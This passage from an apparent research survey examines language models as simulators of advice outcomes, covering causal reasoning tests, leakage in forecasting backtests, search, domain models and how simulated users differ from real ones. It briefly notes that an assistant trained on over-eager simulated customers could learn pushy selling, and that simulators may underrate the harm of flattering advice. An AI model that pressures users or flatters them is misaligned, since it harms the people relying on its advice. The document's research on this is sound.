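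The simulator's prompt could truthfully include a similar explanation when an assistant is in training. If the assistant writes two answers to the same message, the difference between them gives no further information about the person, because the assistant knew only the message. The prompt could also specify the person's savings, health and family before either answer appears, and keep them the same for both. Both changes would be natural to try, but the evidence for them comes from grocery prices, opinion surveys and recommendations of books and films, where little depends on the outcome.

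### Tests of what-if questions

A simulator can reproduce the past perfectly and still mispredict the effect of an intervention. In *Reproducing History Is Not Enough* (2026), Abdul-Muumin, Amiri Golilarz and colleagues studied simulation programs that language models had written for processes such as loan applications. In one set of records, every applicant had taken exactly a day to fill in a form. One program ignored the recorded durations and always assumed a day, so it matched the history completely. For a hypothetical applicant who finished the form in one second, it predicted a completion time a day too late.

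Programs written by two Claude models gave 277 wrong answers (4.4% of the total) to questions of this kind. Accepting answers only from programs that reproduced the recorded history still left 207 of them. Abdul-Muumin and colleagues then made small changes to the inputs and checked that the right outputs changed and that nothing earlier did, which is the logic of a negative control. This left 5 wrong answers while still accepting 80.1% of all answers. Most of these checks would be unavailable for a career or an illness, which lacks the written rules and exact reference answers that these processes have, but checking that earlier events stay the same would still work.

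To answer a counterfactual question, a model must infer hidden facts from what has already happened before it can predict the effect of a change. *Executable Counterfactuals* (2025) isolates this step with short computer programs. o4-mini and other reasoning models of that time predicted the effect of a change almost perfectly when the question revealed a hidden variable, but got fewer than half right when they had to infer it from the program's output. A simulator has to make the same kind of inference when someone reports that a week of rest hasn't helped.

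Open questions are harder to mark. In *The Illusion of What If*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) asked six recent models 220 such questions, including what would have happened if smartphones had never become common. GPT-5.5 scored highest, with 64.62 out of 100. GPT-5.4, an earlier model from the same company, graded the answers on how well the causal explanation held together and covered the expected mechanisms. The scores can't measure whether the predictions are true, since nobody knows what would have happened.

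Real policies allow a more direct test, and *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (2026) reports that models predicted their effects correctly 79.6% of the time. An easy yes-or-no format, on which the models scored 98.7%, raised this average. They scored 69.3% on cases where the effect could plausibly go either way. They did worst where the answer defies intuition, scoring 39% on fines for parents who collect their children late from daycare and 38% on laws that let people carry guns in public.

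### Whether written experiments are enough

A good reply to the argument from training data is that language models also train on medical trials, statistics textbooks and countless explanations of why things happen. Any of these models can explain that sick people see doctors more often, but that doctors don't cause the sickness. The Causal Hierarchy Theorem applies only in the absence of causal assumptions, and the training texts supply many. Xun (2026) notes in *Evidence-Type Competition* that earlier researchers found GPT models did well on everyday causal questions. Other researchers showed that a system trained only on passive data could learn to find causes by experiment, and that explanations in words helped even when the training data were completely confounded. However, that system could run its own experiments when tested, which a simulator of advice cannot do.

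Xun's own results suggest that training on experiments may not be enough. The study used small models and artificial worlds in which raising one quantity increases another, but a hidden common cause makes the two move in opposite directions in ordinary observations. Training on a larger share of experimental data made the predicted effects stronger but left their sign wrong. The evidence in the prompt mattered more. The models got the direction wrong in 29 of 50 worlds when the prompt contained only observations, in 19 when it mixed observations and experiments, and in 4, about as many as chance would produce, when it contained only experiments. Deleting the observations from the mixed prompts restored much of the lost ability without retraining.

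Most of these models had about 26 million parameters and learned from numbers alone, so the results may not carry over to large language models. But they agree with what Gui and Toubia found in GPT-4o-mini. Its predictions improved once the prompt said that the prices were random, which means the model had some relevant causal knowledge that it hadn't used. Both findings support the part of the reply that says models may have much of the knowledge and careful prompts may bring it out.

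A simulator also has to combine causal knowledge, such as the fact that doctors help, with correct frequencies, such as how many of the people who ask for advice are severely ill. Plečko and colleagues compared models' answers with statistics on the US population, using a scale where 0 is no better than spreading the probability evenly over the answers and 100 is indistinguishable from the data. On the simpler questions, relating one trait to one outcome, the highest average score was 41. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

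The daycare fines are a difficult case for the reply. A much-cited field study in Israel found that fining parents for late collection made more of them late. Current models have almost certainly seen accounts of the study, but they still mostly predicted that fines would reduce lateness. (The gun-law result is harder to interpret because the evidence is more disputed.) A model may not use a counter-intuitive experimental result even if it has read about it. Good advice is sometimes counter-intuitive too, and a simulator that falls back on the intuitive prediction would train the assistant not to give it.

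## Facts the simulator lacks, and how to supply them

The models' training data almost certainly included accounts of the daycare study, but it lacks many of the facts that determine how advice turns out. Some are too recent. A language model learns from text collected up to a certain date, its knowledge cutoff, so by itself it has no information about later interest rates, tax rules or layoffs. Others are private, such as a person's savings, blood pressure or visa conditions. Still others are unrecorded, such as whether an undecided manager will close the person's team, or how lonely someone would be in a new city.

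Search can often supply a recent fact, and the person can supply a private one. If nobody has recorded a fact, a simulator can at best assign sensible probabilities to the possibilities.

### Typical values in place of missing facts

When a fact is missing, a language model fills in something plausible. Asked what happens after a 34-year-old nurse receives a $4,000 bill for car repairs, it might write that she pays it from her $6,000 of savings. The $6,000 comes from texts about people like her, not from her bank account. The model could have written the same sentence with her bank statement in the prompt, so an evaluator can't tell from the sentence whether the amount was invented.

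Filling gaps this way can produce wrong predictions even when the average is correct. Suppose half of the people who might have sent the nurse's message have $12,000 in savings and half have nothing. Their average savings are $6,000, which covers the bill, so a simulation of the average person predicts that nobody will have to borrow, when in fact half of them will. Running the simulation a hundred times won't reveal the error if every run assumes savings of about $6,000.

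Real requests for advice leave out many relevant facts. For *AI Financial Advice* (2026), Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues asked roughly 1,000 US adults to describe their finances to a language model and request advice. The descriptions averaged 43 words, and only 34% mentioned a dollar amount. GPT-5.2 often answered with rules of thumb. The saving rates it recommended were multiples of 10% in 30.7% of cases, and 83% of its answers discussed ready cash, usually an emergency fund, though only 6% of people had mentioned ready cash. Building an emergency fund is reasonable advice, but it applies to almost anyone. The study measured advice, not predictions, but a simulator given the same descriptions would lack the same facts.

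### Why tests on past events flatter a simulator

Researchers can use a backtest to estimate how much missing facts reduce a simulator's accuracy. They describe a past situation, have the model predict what followed, and compare the prediction with what happened. Backtests give results at once, whereas a test on today's cases can take years. But a model can also score well on a backtest by recalling the outcome from its training data.

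Suppose researchers ask a model how a restaurant that opened in January 2020 fared. If the model was trained on later text, it may predict an empty dining room and an early bankruptcy because it has read about the pandemic, even if it has read nothing about that restaurant. This would look like foresight, but the model has no knowledge of later events to draw on when someone asks about opening a restaurant next month.

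Testing only on events after a model's stated cutoff may not solve this, because the model may know about some of them, as Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) warn in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*. A version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 gave the date of a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that November, once the prompt told it that its cutoff was November. It may have guessed, since newspapers had already discussed a visit. A stated cutoff may also cover only the main training data and not the human feedback that developers collect later. It is safer to test on events after the model's release.

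Even a faint memory can distort a backtest. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, assume that a remembered outcome pulls the forecast part of the way towards the truth:

forecast = (1 − w) × honest forecast + w × outcome

Here w runs from 0 (no memory) to 1 (perfect recall), and the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. Memory moves the forecast toward the outcome, which multiplies its error by (1 − w) and its Brier score by (1 − w)². If the event happened, a forecast of 40% made without memory scores 0.6² = 0.36. With w = 0.5, the forecast becomes 70% and the score falls by three quarters, to 0.09. The score improves most when the forecast without memory was badly wrong, so memory overstates a simulator's accuracy most on surprising outcomes, which are the ones it would be most likely to miss in real use.

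Zhang and Stadie tested this by training two copies of a Qwen model on the same news-style documents, except that one copy's documents included the outcomes of forecasting questions. One such document per question improved the Brier score by about 0.01, and 64 documents improved it by 0.063. With 64 documents, the gain was 0.010 on the easiest fifth of the questions and 0.128 on the hardest fifth, where the formula had predicted a larger gain.

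Researchers often look for memorised answers by comparing a model's scores before and after its cutoff. Zhang and Stadie show that this comparison can't establish memorisation, because scores also fall as the model's general knowledge goes out of date. They tested five leading models only on questions whose answers became known after the cutoff, and four did better on the earlier questions, by up to 0.061 relative to human forecasters. They propose looking instead for a sudden jump in error at the cutoff, or comparing the model with a similar one that can't have seen the outcomes. Using these methods, they found a clear sign of memorised outcomes in GPT-5.5 and no significant sign in five other models, although the methods could have missed smaller effects.

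A search engine can also expose the simulator to information from after the question's date. Researchers usually restrict the search to pages dated before the question, but dates on the web are unreliable. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, checked 38,879 pages that Google returned under such a restriction for 393 questions. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained major later information, and for 41%, at least one revealed the answer. One article from 2016 included a list of related stories that mentioned a North Korean missile launch in December 2023.

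El Lahib and colleagues then gave the pages to gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, for 93 questions where the search had turned up the answer. The model's Brier score was 0.108 with pages that contained major later information or gave away the answer, and 0.242 with clean pages, about the same as with no search (0.244).

Even with leaky pages filtered out, the order of search results can reveal later events, because search engines rank old pages by their present importance. When Paleka and colleagues restricted a search for "wuhan" to dates before the COVID-19 pandemic, the results prominently featured the city's virology institute.

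The choice of test cases can also reveal the answer. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a question posed as if in 2021: will Queen Elizabeth II live to be 100? A model that can tell it is being tested in 2025 can rule out "yes", because the answer must already be known and she would not have turned 100 until 2026. They also note that companies that close drop out of the news, so a test set compiled from recent articles would contain too few failed start-ups.

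### Asking the person

The simplest way to supply a missing private fact is for the assistant to ask for it before advising, which also gives the simulator the answer. Researchers have still done little to measure how much such questions improve simulated outcomes, but Choukhmane and colleagues tested something similar by replacing people's own messages with a structured one that listed age, income, account balances, job status and average past earnings.

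With the structured message, GPT-5.2's advice became less generic. The share of recommended saving rates that were multiples of 10% fell from 30.7% to 14.6%. When people wrote their own messages, nearly all the withdrawals it recommended in retirement (98.1% in the paper's chart, "over 85%" in its text) followed a popular rule of taking out no more than 4% of savings a year, compared with 8.8% with the structured message. The advice after a job loss also improved. GPT-5.2 had responded to people's own messages by advising them to cut their spending by about half when they lost their jobs, even if they had plenty of savings. With the structured message, the recommended cut was smaller and spending recovered sooner.

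The improvement can't be attributed to the new facts alone, because the structured message also included expected investment returns, tax rules and an instruction for GPT-5.2 to act as a professional adviser. After share prices rose or fell, the advice still made the mistake of letting people's mix of investments drift with the market, and by just as much as before.

Adding information can also introduce errors. When Choukhmane and colleagues added a randomly chosen gender to messages that hadn't mentioned one, GPT-5.2 recommended fewer shares to women. This accounted for about a third of the gender difference in its investment advice; the rest came from men and women writing different messages. Choukhmane thinks the model might be making a reasonable inference about women's circumstances or repeating a bias, Vereckey reports in *AI financial advice is surprisingly good*, an article for MIT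 Sloan.

During training there is often no real person to ask. The person in a logged conversation can no longer answer, and a language model playing the person has to invent an answer. An invented answer fixes the person's savings before the advice appears, which guards against user drift, but the amount is still likely to be typical.

### Search

Search is most useful for facts that are public but newer than the model's training data. *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (Halawi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes an early forecasting system that used search. A language model wrote search queries, GPT-3.5 discarded irrelevant articles and summarised the rest, and GPT-4 made a forecast from the 15 most relevant summaries. On 914 questions from forecasting sites, search improved the Brier score from 0.206 to 0.186, and fine-tuning improved it further to 0.179. The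 combined forecasts of the sites' human users scored 0.149.

*Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models* (2025) tested how well models could predict benchmark scores from descriptions of the experiments. Access to search made GPT-5's predictions slightly better and Qwen3-32B's slightly worse. The researchers had to build their own search tool, because GPT-5's built-in one made it possible to identify roughly 70% of the papers containing the answers.

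Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, tested eight recent models on 287 questions posed as of July 1, 2026, on subjects from economic growth to film openings. They call the test FABench. To keep out later information, they combined an archive of pages saved before that date with web pages that a separate model had screened. Search helped all eight models. Their results for four of them, converted to Brier scores, are:

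| Model | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.209 | 0.173 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.202 | 0.181 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.236 | 0.183 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 0.247 | 0.233 |

The archive can't contain later information, and it alone gave about four fifths of the average gain, so leaks probably explain little of that gain. On 54 questions that also had a price on Polymarket, a prediction market, the best three of the eight models did slightly better than the market with search, but all eight did worse than the market without it.

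These results seem to conflict with those of El Lahib and colleagues, who found no benefit from clean pages. But they gave one weaker model a fixed set of pages, averaging more than 70 per question, while the models in FABench could decide what to look for next. In FABench, the models that read more pages also gained more. Claude Opus 5.5 read less than one page per question and gained much less than Kimi K3, which read among the most.

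Even GPT-6 Astra's error was only about 31% lower than that of a forecaster who always says 50%. On 76 of the 287 questions, the models on average did worse than that forecaster both with and without search. With search, 41 forecasts went from worse than that forecaster's to better, and 11 went from better to worse. Wang and colleagues traced some of the failures to specific mistakes. Several models relied on an unofficial launch date from social media instead of a newer official statement. In another case, every published forecast of a film's opening takings was too high, and the models repeated the error. In a third, a model applied one coin's production schedule to a different coin. A simulator could make the same kind of mistake when predicting the consequences of advice, for instance by applying the rules for one type of visa to someone who holds another.

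Search can also make a model's probabilities less accurate. *The Corroboration Illusion* (2026) reports that news articles raised a small Qwen model's average forecast from 0.33 to 0.49, although only about 15% of the events happened. The model's Brier score worsened from 0.159 to 0.250, even though the model became slightly better at telling likely events from unlikely ones. The forecasts may have risen because journalists mostly write about an event when somebody thinks it may happen.

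Larger gains from search may partly reflect the choice of questions. In *Hindcast* (2026), search helped eight of nine models and improved Qwen3-32B's Brier score from 0.234 to 0.179. But Wang and colleagues point out that this test kept only questions for which the Reddit posts in its archive strongly supported the side that turned out to be right.

All this evidence concerns public matters. Halawi and colleagues counted "overly personal" questions among the flaws of their raw data. A search can find the average savings of nurses in their thirties, but that only gives the simulator a better estimate of what a typical nurse of that age has saved.

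### Running code

Some consequences can be calculated from the facts, such as the monthly payment on a loan or the date when savings run out. A language model can write and run a short program to work these out instead of guessing. Forecasting agents have been able to run code since at least 2024, when *Reasoning and Tools for Human-Level Forecasting* described a system that could run simulations in Python.

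Writing the calculation down can also reveal which facts are missing. *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026) describes a method in which GPT-5.4 first builds a quantitative model of the question and then searches for the numbers to put in it. Compared with searching first, this cut the average number of web searches from 23.9 to 11.7 and improved the Brier score from 0.0882 to 0.0802. The test had only 37 questions, so the gain in accuracy could easily be due to chance.

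A program can carry out the wrong calculation perfectly, as some of the programs that Abdul-Muumin and colleagues studied did. If a mortgage program leaves out property tax, its monthly total looks as exact as a correct one.

### Domain models

For many questions, experts have already built a suitable model. A tax calculator applies one country's rules for a given year to a person's income. A disease-risk model estimates the chance of something like a heart attack from age, blood pressure and other measurements. An economic life-cycle model follows a person's income, spending and savings through working life and retirement. The language model then only has to turn the conversation into inputs and explain the results.

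The study by Choukhmane and colleagues works this way, though they used it to examine advice and not to train an assistant. GPT-5.2 gives the advice, and a life-cycle model calculates the consequences. The procedure repeats the same steps for every year of a simulated life, from age 22 to 89:

1. A program takes the person's current age, income, job status and savings.
2. It picks a message by a survey participant in a similar position and replaces any such figures in the message with the simulated person's own.
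3. GPT-5.2 answers in at most 200 words.
4. A smaller model, GPT-5 Mini, converts the answer into dollar amounts for spending, saving and four types of investment.
5. The life-cycle model draws pay changes, job losses and investment returns at random, using probabilities based on US data, and updates the person's finances.

Choukhmane and colleagues simulated 1,000 people, each with different luck, so the results include people who lose their jobs at a bad time as well as people with typical careers. The simulation also shows consequences that a rater would hardly notice in a single answer. GPT-5.2 recommended putting about 3.5 percentage points less into risky investments in response to messages written by women than in response to messages written by men. By age 60, people simulated with the women's messages had about $60,000 (4.1%) less wealth, mostly because of this difference.

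No comparison shows whether a life-cycle model predicts real finances better than a language model would, and the life-cycle model has some clear weaknesses. In one example, GPT-5.2 told a 22-year-old earning $29,480 to save 15–30% of income, adding that even $50 a month was fine. The simulation used the midpoint of the range, 22.5%, or $6,633 a year, but someone who settled for $50 a month would save $600. GPT-5.2 also recommended paying off expensive debts, which could not affect the outcome because nobody in the life-cycle model can borrow. The simulation also assumes that everyone follows the advice, which Choukhmane and colleagues call an important caveat.

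Other domain models have similar limits. A tax calculator goes out of date when the law changes. A disease-risk model usually gives the average risk for people with the same measurements, who may differ in ways it doesn't record. It may also estimate how often people with high blood pressure have heart attacks, but not how many of those heart attacks a treatment would prevent.

### A mortgage decision

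Suppose someone asks whether to buy a flat with a 30-year loan of $300,000 or keep renting. Buying would leave them with $12,000 in savings. Their other living costs are $2,000 a month, and unemployment benefit would pay $1,600.

A simulator with an old cutoff might assume an interest rate of 3%, while a search finds that the current rate is 6%. Code can then calculate the payment exactly:

monthly payment = loan × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

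where r is the monthly interest rate and n the number of payments. At 3%, the payment is $1,265. At 6%, it is $1,799. If the person lost their job, they would be short by 1,799 + 2,000 − 1,600 = $2,199 a month, and their savings would last about five and a half months.

Even a calculation that gets the payment exactly right doesn't show whether the person will be out of work for longer than that. Suppose buying the flat and keeping it is worth 1, having to sell it at a loss is worth 0, and renting is worth 0.8. Buying is then better only if the chance of a forced sale is below 20%. A simulator that assumes a typical chance of 8% values buying at 0.92, which is higher than renting. But if the person's employer is about to lose its main customer, the chance might be 30%, which would make buying worth 0.70 and renting the better choice.

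The assistant could ask how secure the job is, and search might turn up news about the employer. A life-cycle model could supply the rate of job loss for similar workers. If the employer hasn't decided anything yet, some uncertainty will remain, and the simulator should represent it instead of replacing it with one typical case. Suppose that four fifths of the people who send this message have secure jobs and a 2.5% chance of a forced sale, while the rest have a 30% chance. The average is still 8%. If people know which group they belong to and follow the advice, two possible answers are worth:

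- "Buy": 0.8 × 0.975 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.92
- "Buy, unless your job is at risk": 0.8 × 0.975 + 0.2 × 0.80 = 0.94

If a simulator assigns everyone the typical 8% and a job that seems safe, it scores both answers at 0.92. Training on its predictions would therefore not reward the assistant for mentioning the job.

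## Predicting how people act on advice

The mortgage calculation and the life-cycle simulation both assumed that people do what the assistant tells them. But people may also follow only part of the advice, misread it or ignore it. The formula for the value of an answer includes the probability of each action as the factor P(action | situation, answer). A simulator that gets this probability wrong can rank answers wrongly even if it models everything else about the person and the world correctly.

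Suppose someone with credit card debt asks for help. Answer A is a strict budget that would clear the debt in a year, and answer B is an automatic payment of $150 a month. Following A is worth 1, following B is worth 0.7, and carrying on as before is worth 0.2. If everyone follows the advice, A is better. If only 20% of people keep to the budget, while 80% set up the payment, B is better:

- V(A) = 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.36
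- V(B) = 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.60

A simulator with the right figure for B will still rank A first if it predicts that more than half of people keep to the budget. It will also rank A first if it assumes that people follow both answers at the same rate, whatever that rate is. Simulating people as too obedient therefore biases the ranking towards demanding advice.

### Medical advice that people did not use

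A large experiment shows how far people's decisions can fall short of good medical advice. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of a patient's symptoms and asked what might be wrong and what the patient should do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some participants could consult one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and the rest used whatever they would normally use at home.

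When the researchers gave the full descriptions directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. In conversations with participants, the models did so in about 69%. One reason was that people left out information. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely, and in 16 of them the first message contained only part of the necessary information. The participants' own final answers included a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases, so many people did not use a correct suggestion they had received. Picking out the correct suggestions was not easy, since the models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation and only 34% of these were correct. Participants without a model did better at naming conditions and about equally well at choosing what to do.

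Bean and colleagues then repeated the experiment with a language model in place of each participant. The assistants scored better with these simulated patients than with people. The simulated results also varied less and correlated only weakly with the results from people. A developer who used the simulated patients to find an assistant's weaknesses would often have misjudged where it fails with people.

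The three assistants are now old, and newer ones may ask better questions. The experiment also measured what participants understood and chose while imagining an illness, and a frightened person with a real headache might behave differently.

### Sounding human and deciding like a human

Simulated patients can talk convincingly and still act differently from real ones. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) distinguishes communicative fidelity, which is how closely simulated people match real people in how they talk, from decision fidelity, which is how closely they match them in what they decide. A simulated customer could write perfect slang but accept every offer, or buy exactly what a real customer would despite writing in stiff, formal sentences. Decision fidelity matters more for predicting consequences.

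Most comparisons of simulated users with real people measure what users say rather than what they do. In *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations*, Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025) collected 2,124 conversations in which 146 people asked an assistant to help them plan a trip, plan a meal, choose a gift or learn a new skill, and 1,856 in which a language model played the user. The simulated users promised to follow the assistant's suggestions in 95.6% of conversations, while the real people did so in 13.6%. In conversations about learning a skill, the figures were 99.4% and 5.3%.

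People don't always do what they promise, and many take advice without announcing it, so the gap in behaviour is probably smaller than the gap in promises. The promises can still distort a consequence simulator's predictions, because a language model that continues the story after "thanks, I'll follow your plan" will tend to write about someone who follows the plan.

### Customers who had been told what to want

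τ-bench tests how well an AI agent handles requests from customers of an airline or an online shop, with a language model normally playing the customer. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer and compared them with 31 simulators on the same 165 tasks. They scored similarity from 0 to 100 by combining six measures, including style, reactions to mistakes and the agent's success rate. The best simulator scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another.

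The simulated customers were too helpful, supplying order numbers and email addresses before the agent asked and rarely complaining. Only 1% of the messages GPT-4o wrote as a customer were short, compared with 29% of people's messages. The agent, GPT-5.2, completed 63.6% of the tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers. Generally more capable models did not reliably simulate customers better, except among OpenAI's GPT models.

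Zhou and colleagues also asked people and models to rate the service. GPT-5.1 rated the experience more favourably than people did, especially on how human the agent seemed and on willingness to use it again, but was slightly stricter about whether the agent had completed the task. In RLHS, one model acted as both customer and evaluator, so errors in either role could enter the training signal.

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) studied the shop tasks with participants from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. They first showed that the same agent's success rate depended on the simulator, at 67.0% when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did.

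They then picked 18 tasks, three from each of six difficulty levels, based on how many times out of five the agent had succeeded with a simulated customer. The agent succeeded with 30.8% of the American participants on the tasks where it had always failed in simulation, and with 39.0% on the tasks where it had succeeded three times out of five. Some of this difference from the simulation is chance, because an agent can fail five times in a row at a task it sometimes completes, and a second set of simulated attempts would also have moved towards the middle. But chance seems unlikely to account for all of it. Most of the disagreement disappears in the average, because the simulated success rate across the six levels was 50% by construction, close to the 45.2% for American participants, while the typical gap at a given level was 15.1 percentage points.

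The gap also varied between groups. It was 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among participants aged 18 to 34, it was larger for people in India, Kenya and Nigeria than for speakers of Standard American English. A simulator that works well on average may therefore mispredict how advice affects particular groups.

All these customers, human and simulated, were told what to want. Someone who has agreed to return a parcel for a study won't decide halfway through that it isn't worth the trouble, the way people who ask for advice often do.

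### Customers who were free to leave

Chen had records from a Chinese matchmaking service, where an AI sales agent talks to parents looking for a partner for their adult child. These parents were real customers who could lose interest. Of 2,790 conversations, 793 ended in a verified payment.

To compare simulated customers with real ones, Chen cut off a real conversation at three points, 30%, 60% and 90% of the way through the customer's messages. At each point, a language model received the conversation so far, along with the customer's real age, income and other details, and wrote the customer's next message. A second model labelled both this message and the customer's real one by how close the customer seemed to buying: resisting (0), exploring (1), engaging (2), considering (3) or deciding (4). The depth bias is the simulated message's label minus the real message's label. Because both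 messages follow the same history and are labelled by the same model, many possible errors cancel.

The main results come from 374 conversations with Claude as the simulator:

| | Resisting, real | Resisting, simulated | Considering, real | Considering, simulated | Average depth bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers who did not buy | 25.1% | 13.5% | 21.9% | 40.1% | +0.40 |
| Customers who bought | 16.0% | 13.6% | 33.7% | 46.6% | +0.09 |

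Chen calls this the disengagement deficit. When a real parent wrote "busy", the simulated parent asked how much it cost. The simulator presented people who were losing interest as thinking it over. It did not invent purchases, since the share of non-buyers who seemed about to pay was 4.3% in both the real and simulated messages. A simulator built on DeepSeek gave almost the same biases (+0.43 and +0.10), and the difference between the groups remained when DeepSeek did the labelling.

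The average bias for buyers understates the errors, because the biases of +0.20 at the first point, +0.28 at the second and −0.20 at the third partly cancel. For non-buyers, the bias rose from +0.25 to +0.43 to +0.50. In both groups, the simulated customers were too interested for much of the conversation. Near the end, the real buyers had nearly made up their minds and many of the non-buyers were backing out, but the simulated customers stayed somewhere in between.

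Chen then added a prompt telling the simulator that real parents may be uninterested, impatient or silent. The bias fell to +0.10 for non-buyers but became −0.19 for buyers, because the simulated buyers now seemed too reluctant. The difference between the groups barely changed, from 0.30 to 0.29. Chen concludes that the model could now act uninterested but still couldn't tell which parents should be, and that prompting can't fix the problem.

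A less pessimistic explanation is that the simulator doesn't know what the customer intends. Suppose two customers have identical profiles and have written identical messages so far. One is about to write "busy" (scored 0) and leave, and the other is about to ask the price (scored 3) and will later buy. The best possible simulator can't tell them apart, so it predicts each reply half the time, for an average score of 1.5. Its bias is +1.5 for the customer who leaves and −1.5 for the one who buys. By Chen's measure this is a serious failure, though no simulator could do better with the same text. Chen argues that the simulator lacks no information because it sees the same history as the customer, but that history doesn't include the customer's intentions.

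A simulator like this should have an average bias of zero across all customers. Chen's samples contain about as many buyers as non-buyers, but only 28% of the service's customers bought. Weighted by the real shares, the average bias is about +0.31 for the original prompt and +0.02 for the one that permits disinterest. So the original simulator made customers too eager, and the new prompt may have corrected most of that. Chen's data can't show how much of the remaining difference between buyers and non-buyers a better simulator could remove. One way to find out would be to train a model to predict from the early messages who will buy. If it succeeded, the simulator would be missing information in the text.

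The size of the error depended on what the sales agent had just done, which is more worrying for choosing between answers. After a sales pitch, 45.3% of real customers were considering a purchase, compared with 75.2% of simulated ones. After a neutral question, the figures were 3.5% and 4.7%. The simulation overestimated interest by about 30 percentage points after a pitch but only about one after a question, so it can change how the agent's options rank. An assistant trained with such simulated customers could learn to be pushy. Chen reports these figures only for the original prompt, so it is unclear whether giving simulated customers permission to be uninterested would reduce the error.

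These findings come from one preprint by a single author, about a single service in a culture where, as Chen notes, people often refuse indirectly. A language model assigned the labels, and nobody has checked them against human judgement. The method covers only moments when the real customer replied. Despite the paper's title, it measures reluctance in customers' messages, not how many customers left.

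### Pushing back

Another comparison suggests that simulated people can also disagree too much, which may make their errors harder for developers to correct than if they were always too agreeable. Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, took real conversations with ChatGPT in which the assistant had clearly challenged or endorsed an opinion the user had stated. Several current models then wrote the user's next message, and a language model judged whether each real or simulated message disputed what the assistant had said.

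| | Pushed back after a challenge | Pushed back after an endorsement |
|---|---|---|
| Real users | 20.5% | 8.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 27.1% | 27.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.8% | 25.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4% | 23.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 50.0% | 33.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.5% | 7.1% |

Most of the simulators pushed back more often than people did. GPT-6 Luna, the one Huang studied most closely, pushed back equally often whether the assistant had agreed or disagreed with the user. The others pushed back more often after disagreement, as people do, although the Claude models wrote replies for only 200 conversations.

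The reactions of Luna's simulated users depended on whether the assistant was right. When the assistant endorsed a claim that a model judged to be wrong, 12.2% of real users objected, compared with 58.1% of simulated users, who were often disputing an opinion they had stated themselves. In one case, a user claimed that, as seen from outside, nothing ever falls into a black hole. The assistant agreed. The real user then repeated the argument, while the simulated user explained why it was mistaken.

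This matters for advice because flattery is one of the faults simulated hindsight is supposed to correct. If an assistant praises a bad business plan, a simulated person like Luna's may spot the flaw and drop the plan, while most real people carry on with it. The simulator would then underestimate the harm done by the praise. This is an inference from what people wrote, since Huang didn't observe what they did afterwards.

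The findings about Luna are also less certain than they appear in the table. Luna often answered a challenge by saying that the assistant had misunderstood. When a model examined 40 of these messages, about half turned out to insist on the original point. Counting those as pushback would bring Luna closer to real users. One of two alternative judges found almost no difference between Luna and real users in how much they reacted to disagreement. Huang did not plan the analysis of correctness in advance, and the model that judged correctness comes from the same family as Luna.

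### Why simulated people behave differently

Chen argues that language models playing customers keep cooperating because developers train them to be helpful and responsive, with few examples of people who stall, deflect or stop answering. This is plausible, but Chen didn't compare a model before and after that training or test the explanation in any other way. It also doesn't explain why several of Huang's simulators objected more than real users did.

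The instructions given to simulated users are another cause. Chen points out that the simulated customer in τ-bench ends the conversation only once it has achieved its goal, so it can't decide that the goal isn't worth pursuing. A simulator of advice can avoid this by leaving the person's intentions open, but that won't be enough, because Chen's simulated parents were still too interested even though they weren't told to buy.

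Huang suggests that a model asked to play someone with a mistaken belief may react as an expert would, because it still has the information that shows the belief is wrong. User drift can make the prediction less accurate, since the advice changes the traits that the simulator assumes the user has.

Simulated people also vary too little. *What Would GPT Click* (Kuric, Demcak and Krajcovic, 2026) used data from twelve studies in which 3,431 people saw a picture of a screen and clicked where they would go to complete a task. GPT-4.1 was asked to predict the clicks of a whole group like the participants. It correctly predicted the most popular place to click in 71% of the 45 tasks, but its overall distribution of clicks differed significantly from the participants' in 53%. The participants' clicks were spread over an average of 9.0 different places per task, compared with 5.4 in the predictions,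 and GPT-4.1 usually gave one place the great majority of the clicks.

The best advice can depend on the less common ways people act on it. If 70% of patients follow an instruction correctly and 30% take a double dose, a simulator that predicts only the usual reaction will miss the harm. Kuric and colleagues found that detailed descriptions of people, more random sampling and a newer model that reasons before it answers brought no worthwhile improvement. The three researchers work for UXtweak, a company whose platform runs user studies, so they have some interest in the result.

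### Making simulated people more realistic

Prompts often fix one error and create another. Zhou and colleagues wrote instructions for GPT-5-mini based on how their human participants had behaved. Its messages became more human in some ways, but on 50 tasks its overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and the gap between simulated and real success rates grew.

Huang gave Luna examples of how real users had replied in similar situations. Luna then pushed back in about 24% of cases, which was closer to the real rate, but it still did so as often after an endorsement as after a challenge. A different prompt, which told Luna to rely only on knowledge the user had shown and to react to whether the assistant agreed, made it respond to disagreement about as much as people do. But Luna still objected to 52.0% of the challenges judged to be wrong, compared with 53.7% before, so the prompt did little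 to keep the model's own knowledge out of its replies.

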